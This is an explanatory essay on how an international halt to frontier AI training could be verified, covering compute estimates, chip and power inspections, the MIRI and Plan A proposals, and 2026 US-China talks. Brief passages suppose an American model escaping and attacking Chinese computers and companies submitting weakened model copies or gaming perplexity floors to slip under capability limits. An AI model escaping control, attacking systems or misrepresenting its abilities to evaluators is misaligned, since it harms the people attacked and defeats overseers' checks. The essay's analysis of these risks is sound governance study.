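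Inspectors would also need to know how much computing goes into each training run, usually measured as the total number of arithmetic operations. A thousand chips that each perform 10^15 useful operations per second will perform 10^24 in about twelve days. An inspector who knows how many chips ran, and for how long, can therefore calculate an upper limit on the size of a run without seeing the model. People without that access tend to make poor estimates. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that public estimates of the computing used to train Claude models have typically been too high.

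The same chips can train a new model or run an old one, a dual-use problem like the one behind the Baruch Plan. Network traffic can help distinguish the two, because conventional training makes thousands of chips exchange data constantly, while a finished model can run on a few. But in reinforcement learning, a model practices tasks and learns from the results, and much of the computing goes into running the model, which could look like ordinary use from the outside.

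Research is the hardest thing to check, since a better algorithm may exist only in a few people's heads. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year, so after four years a developer would need about an eightieth as much. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress. A treaty that limited chips but not research would therefore weaken every year and might fail suddenly.

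At the speed assumed above, a hidden project with 10,000 chips could perform 10^26 operations in about four months. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer operations than that. At 2025 prices the chips would cost roughly $300 million, which is little for a major power. The project would also need chips for the experiments that come before a final run, but a state could still afford the total.

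### From a declaration to a response

In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes that owners of AI chips report their computing to their own government and to a new international agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Later, the hardware would also send figures directly to the agency, which could compare them with the owner's.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a Chinese company declares 50,000 chips at one site and says they only run finished models. Inspectors count the chips and match their serial numbers to factory records. If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the site should draw 70 megawatts, but the electricity records show 100. The extra 30 megawatts could be powering about 21,000 undeclared chips, or inefficient cooling and ordinary servers.

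The inspectors then ask to see the rest of the site at short notice, which arms-control negotiators call a challenge inspection. If they find more chips, they register them and examine what the chips have been used for. If China refuses them entry, the matter passes to governments. Under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, governments would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could go as far as disrupting the project.

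The 21,000 chips could perform 10^24 operations in about 13 hours, so a forbidden run of that size might finish before inspectors arrived. Because inspections would often catch a violation only afterward, a safe limit has to be low enough that one violation does not produce a dangerous system.

### A halt led by Washington and Beijing

Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades. The two countries would be the first members of the agreement's executive council. Other states with enough power or influence over AI could join the council later, and the coalition would try to bring in nearly every country.

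A pause limited to one or both countries would not last. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. The gap between the two countries' best public models has since shrunk to about three months. If both countries stopped but nobody else did, another developer might reach the frontier in a couple of years.

Under the agreement, anyone could carry out a training run below 10^22 operations without permission. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and the coalition would prohibit anything larger. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, both above the upper limit. People could go on using these models, but nobody could train another on that scale.

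Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia data center chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the speed assumed earlier, 16 chips would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations, so a small laboratory could break the rule on monitoring fairly easily. Breaking the prohibition would take about two years, because it requires 10^24 operations. Better algorithms would reduce this margin, which is one reason Scher and colleagues want to restrict research too.

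They would prohibit research that advances frontier AI or makes the agreement harder to verify, with exceptions for specific applications such as self-driving cars. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the prohibited research. Governments would watch for violations through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Inspectors would also check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm would suggest secret research.

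Scher and colleagues acknowledge that tracking scientists in this way could help an authoritarian government. They answer that a superintelligence controlled by perhaps one to ten people would be worse. The comparison is fair if superintelligence is close, but someone who expects it to take 50 years would be accepting surveillance now to avoid a distant danger.

The design has two other weak points. Because it leaves existing chips in place so that people can keep using AI, a country that openly quit the agreement could start training at once. Destroying the chips and the factories might delay that country by a decade or more. The agreement also controls training much more than use. If an AI that can do much of AI research already exists, its owner could make progress just by running it, and the coalition would need more invasive controls. Scher and colleagues wanted to stop before that point.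 By September 2026, Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) was reporting warnings that AI systems could soon improve themselves.

An existing American crash program would have to stop its large training runs, put its chips under monitoring, admit inspectors and let them question its researchers. It could keep running models it had already trained, but it could no longer pursue AGI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead. Some of the program's staff might have a role later, because one condition for lifting the restrictions could be a cautious, globally monitored project.

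### A slower race in public

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, a scenario in which a deal between Washington and Beijing delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. AI development continues, but all AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. According to a summary, *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), AI advances rapidly in the early 2030s, then pauses in the middle of the decade at the level of human geniuses so that researchers can work on alignment. Companies later deploy millions of these AIs.

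Open research would let every government see which methods looked dangerous. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a commentary on the plan, describes this benefit in its subtitle, "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that". Openness would also make rivals less afraid of a surprise. But a hidden project could read everything too, and start from the frontier without having to discover anything itself.

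Plan A would track 98.5% of chips through audited sites, according to its summary. If a country had ten million chips, the remaining 1.5% would be 150,000, enough to perform 10^26 operations in about eight days. Under the MIRI agreement, a hidden stock of that size would be a disaster because everyone else would have stopped. Under Plan A, the legal projects would have about 66 times as many chips and would still be improving, so a cheater would find it harder to get ahead.

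That protection is incomplete, because the legal projects would be holding back on purpose. A hidden project could use all its chips for the research the others had agreed to avoid. The scenario's team doesn't claim to have solved this. *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and still have "substantial uncertainty".

The plan also has a tight schedule. It assumes that the necessary verification technology would take one or two years to develop, and that governments would have ten years before anyone could build computing power that nobody can track. If those ten years began with the deal in 2029, they would end just before superintelligence arrived.

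A national program could survive under Plan A, but it would have to open its sites to auditors, keep to a pace agreed with China, and publish its research, including whatever had put it ahead. Congress would then be paying for discoveries that Chinese companies could use immediately. This might be harder to defend in Washington than a halt, in which nobody gains. Beijing would find it much more attractive than a halt, since China is behind and could catch up.

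### Whether a classified program would be harder to inspect

Scher and colleagues think large, secret, state-run AI facilities probably did not exist when they wrote, but warn that such facilities could undermine an agreement. A classified crash program might build the first ones.

A foreign government can learn a great deal about private AI companies without spying, because they apply for building permits, report to investors and lose employees to competitors. A classified program could put its chips on a military base and prosecute staff who talked about them. The MIRI agreement relies on interviews and whistleblowers to detect forbidden research, and these would be of little use if speaking to an inspector were a crime. Inspectors on the base might also see unrelated weapons. This would give the armed forces a legitimate reason to keep them out, but Chinese officials could not easily tell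 whether it was the real reason.

A single government project could also make an agreement easier to verify and enforce. It might use three or four large sites, while private industry uses dozens. The president could order the project to stop, whereas stopping several companies might require a new law and years in court. One agency would know where everything was and could answer for it. Military secrecy does not always prevent inspection, since Soviet and American inspectors visited each other's missile bases under the 1987 INF Treaty.

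These advantages depend on the program replacing private development. The Commission's contract-based program would not replace it, so China would have to monitor commercial data centers as well as any secret sites. Having one responsible authority also helps more with stopping a known project than with proving that there is no second one, because a government that has just revealed a secret laboratory will struggle to convince anyone that it has no others.

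*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recommends that a national project include a team to develop verification technology, explore controls built into the chips, and work with other countries on common standards. If the team started early enough, engineers could put the AI machines in a separate building with its own power supply, so that inspectors could count chips and measure electricity use without walking through the rest of the base. The team would be useful even if negotiations failed, because it could tell American officials what a hidden Chinese project might look like.

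### What governments and companies did in 2026

Governments talked about AI in 2026, and companies asked for limits, but none of the main initiatives restricts what anyone may train.

| Initiative | Governments taking part | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue and incident channel, September | United States and China | Both promised to talk and to set up the channel |
| Security Council briefing, September | Council members, as listeners | Nobody |
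| Understanding on military AI, November | United States and China | Both leaders, politically, with no announced means of checking |
| OpenAI's proposed capability limits, November | None | Nobody, unless the companies agree |
| Anthropic's reply, December | None | Nobody |

Trump and Xi agreed at their Washington summit in September to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and create a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would count. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese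 statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) calls it AI. A treaty would need a single definition, though the difference hardly matters for a hotline.

The channel could still be useful if, for example, an American model escaped and attacked Chinese computers, because a quick warning might keep Beijing from treating the attack as an act of war. But each government decides what to report, so the channel cannot reveal something that one of them wants to hide. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups it set up.

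Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the dialogue to go a little further, saying in a November 10 speech that the two countries would exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Shared tests would help with any later limit on model capabilities, since both sides would have to measure those capabilities in the same way. But exchanging methods doesn't require either country to let the other test its models. Trump had also said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

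After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first referred to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions", a much smaller category. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports only a general call by Xi to coordinate on AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Even a precise agreement would be very hard to verify, because satellite images can show a missile but not whether an officer thought about the target before pressing a button.

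That same week, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centers. Bessent also said that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy because it was trying to build its own supply, though he thinks it is many years behind. If China succeeds, its chips would be harder to track because they would go from Chinese factories to Chinese data centers without passing through a foreign company that keeps records. Inspectors would then need access to the factories too.

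On September 23, two days before the White House announced the dialogue, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, briefed the UN Security Council. AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that AI, if managed poorly, "could be a risk to humanity as a whole". *AI CEOs Warn UN Security Council of Humanity-Level Risks, Urge Global Standards* (Swartz, 2026) describes Altman and Amodei as asking governments to act because self-regulation is no longer enough, which put them at odds with Trump. The Council can pass resolutions that bind every UN member, but the United States and China can each veto them.

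### Limits on what models can do

OpenAI made a more specific proposal on November 30. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

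Unlike the MIRI thresholds, these limits would apply to a model's ability, however much computing its training used. They would address the main weakness of a computing limit, which is that a company with a much better algorithm could train a more capable model without exceeding it. Under an ability limit, that company would reach the limit sooner. But measuring ability requires access to the model, including unreleased versions, whereas an inspector can estimate computing from chips and electricity.

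OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as unsure about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity, so the rule would set a floor that no company could go below without showing its safeguards.

Kaplan replied on December 4. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected a perplexity floor to push companies toward more reinforcement learning. A company could keep a model's perplexity just above the floor and then train it to write software or plan attacks, which might make it far more dangerous without improving its predictions of ordinary text.

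Cheating would also differ from cheating on an ordinary benchmark. Companies usually want high scores, so testers worry that a model has seen the questions in advance. Under a limit, a company whose model was near the limit would want a low score and could submit a weakened copy. Testers would need to confirm that they had the model the company really used, which again raises the problem of access. That problem would be much harder for American and Chinese companies to solve without their governments. A voluntary agreement among American companies could at least test the method at home, but DeepSeek and Alibaba could continue without restriction.
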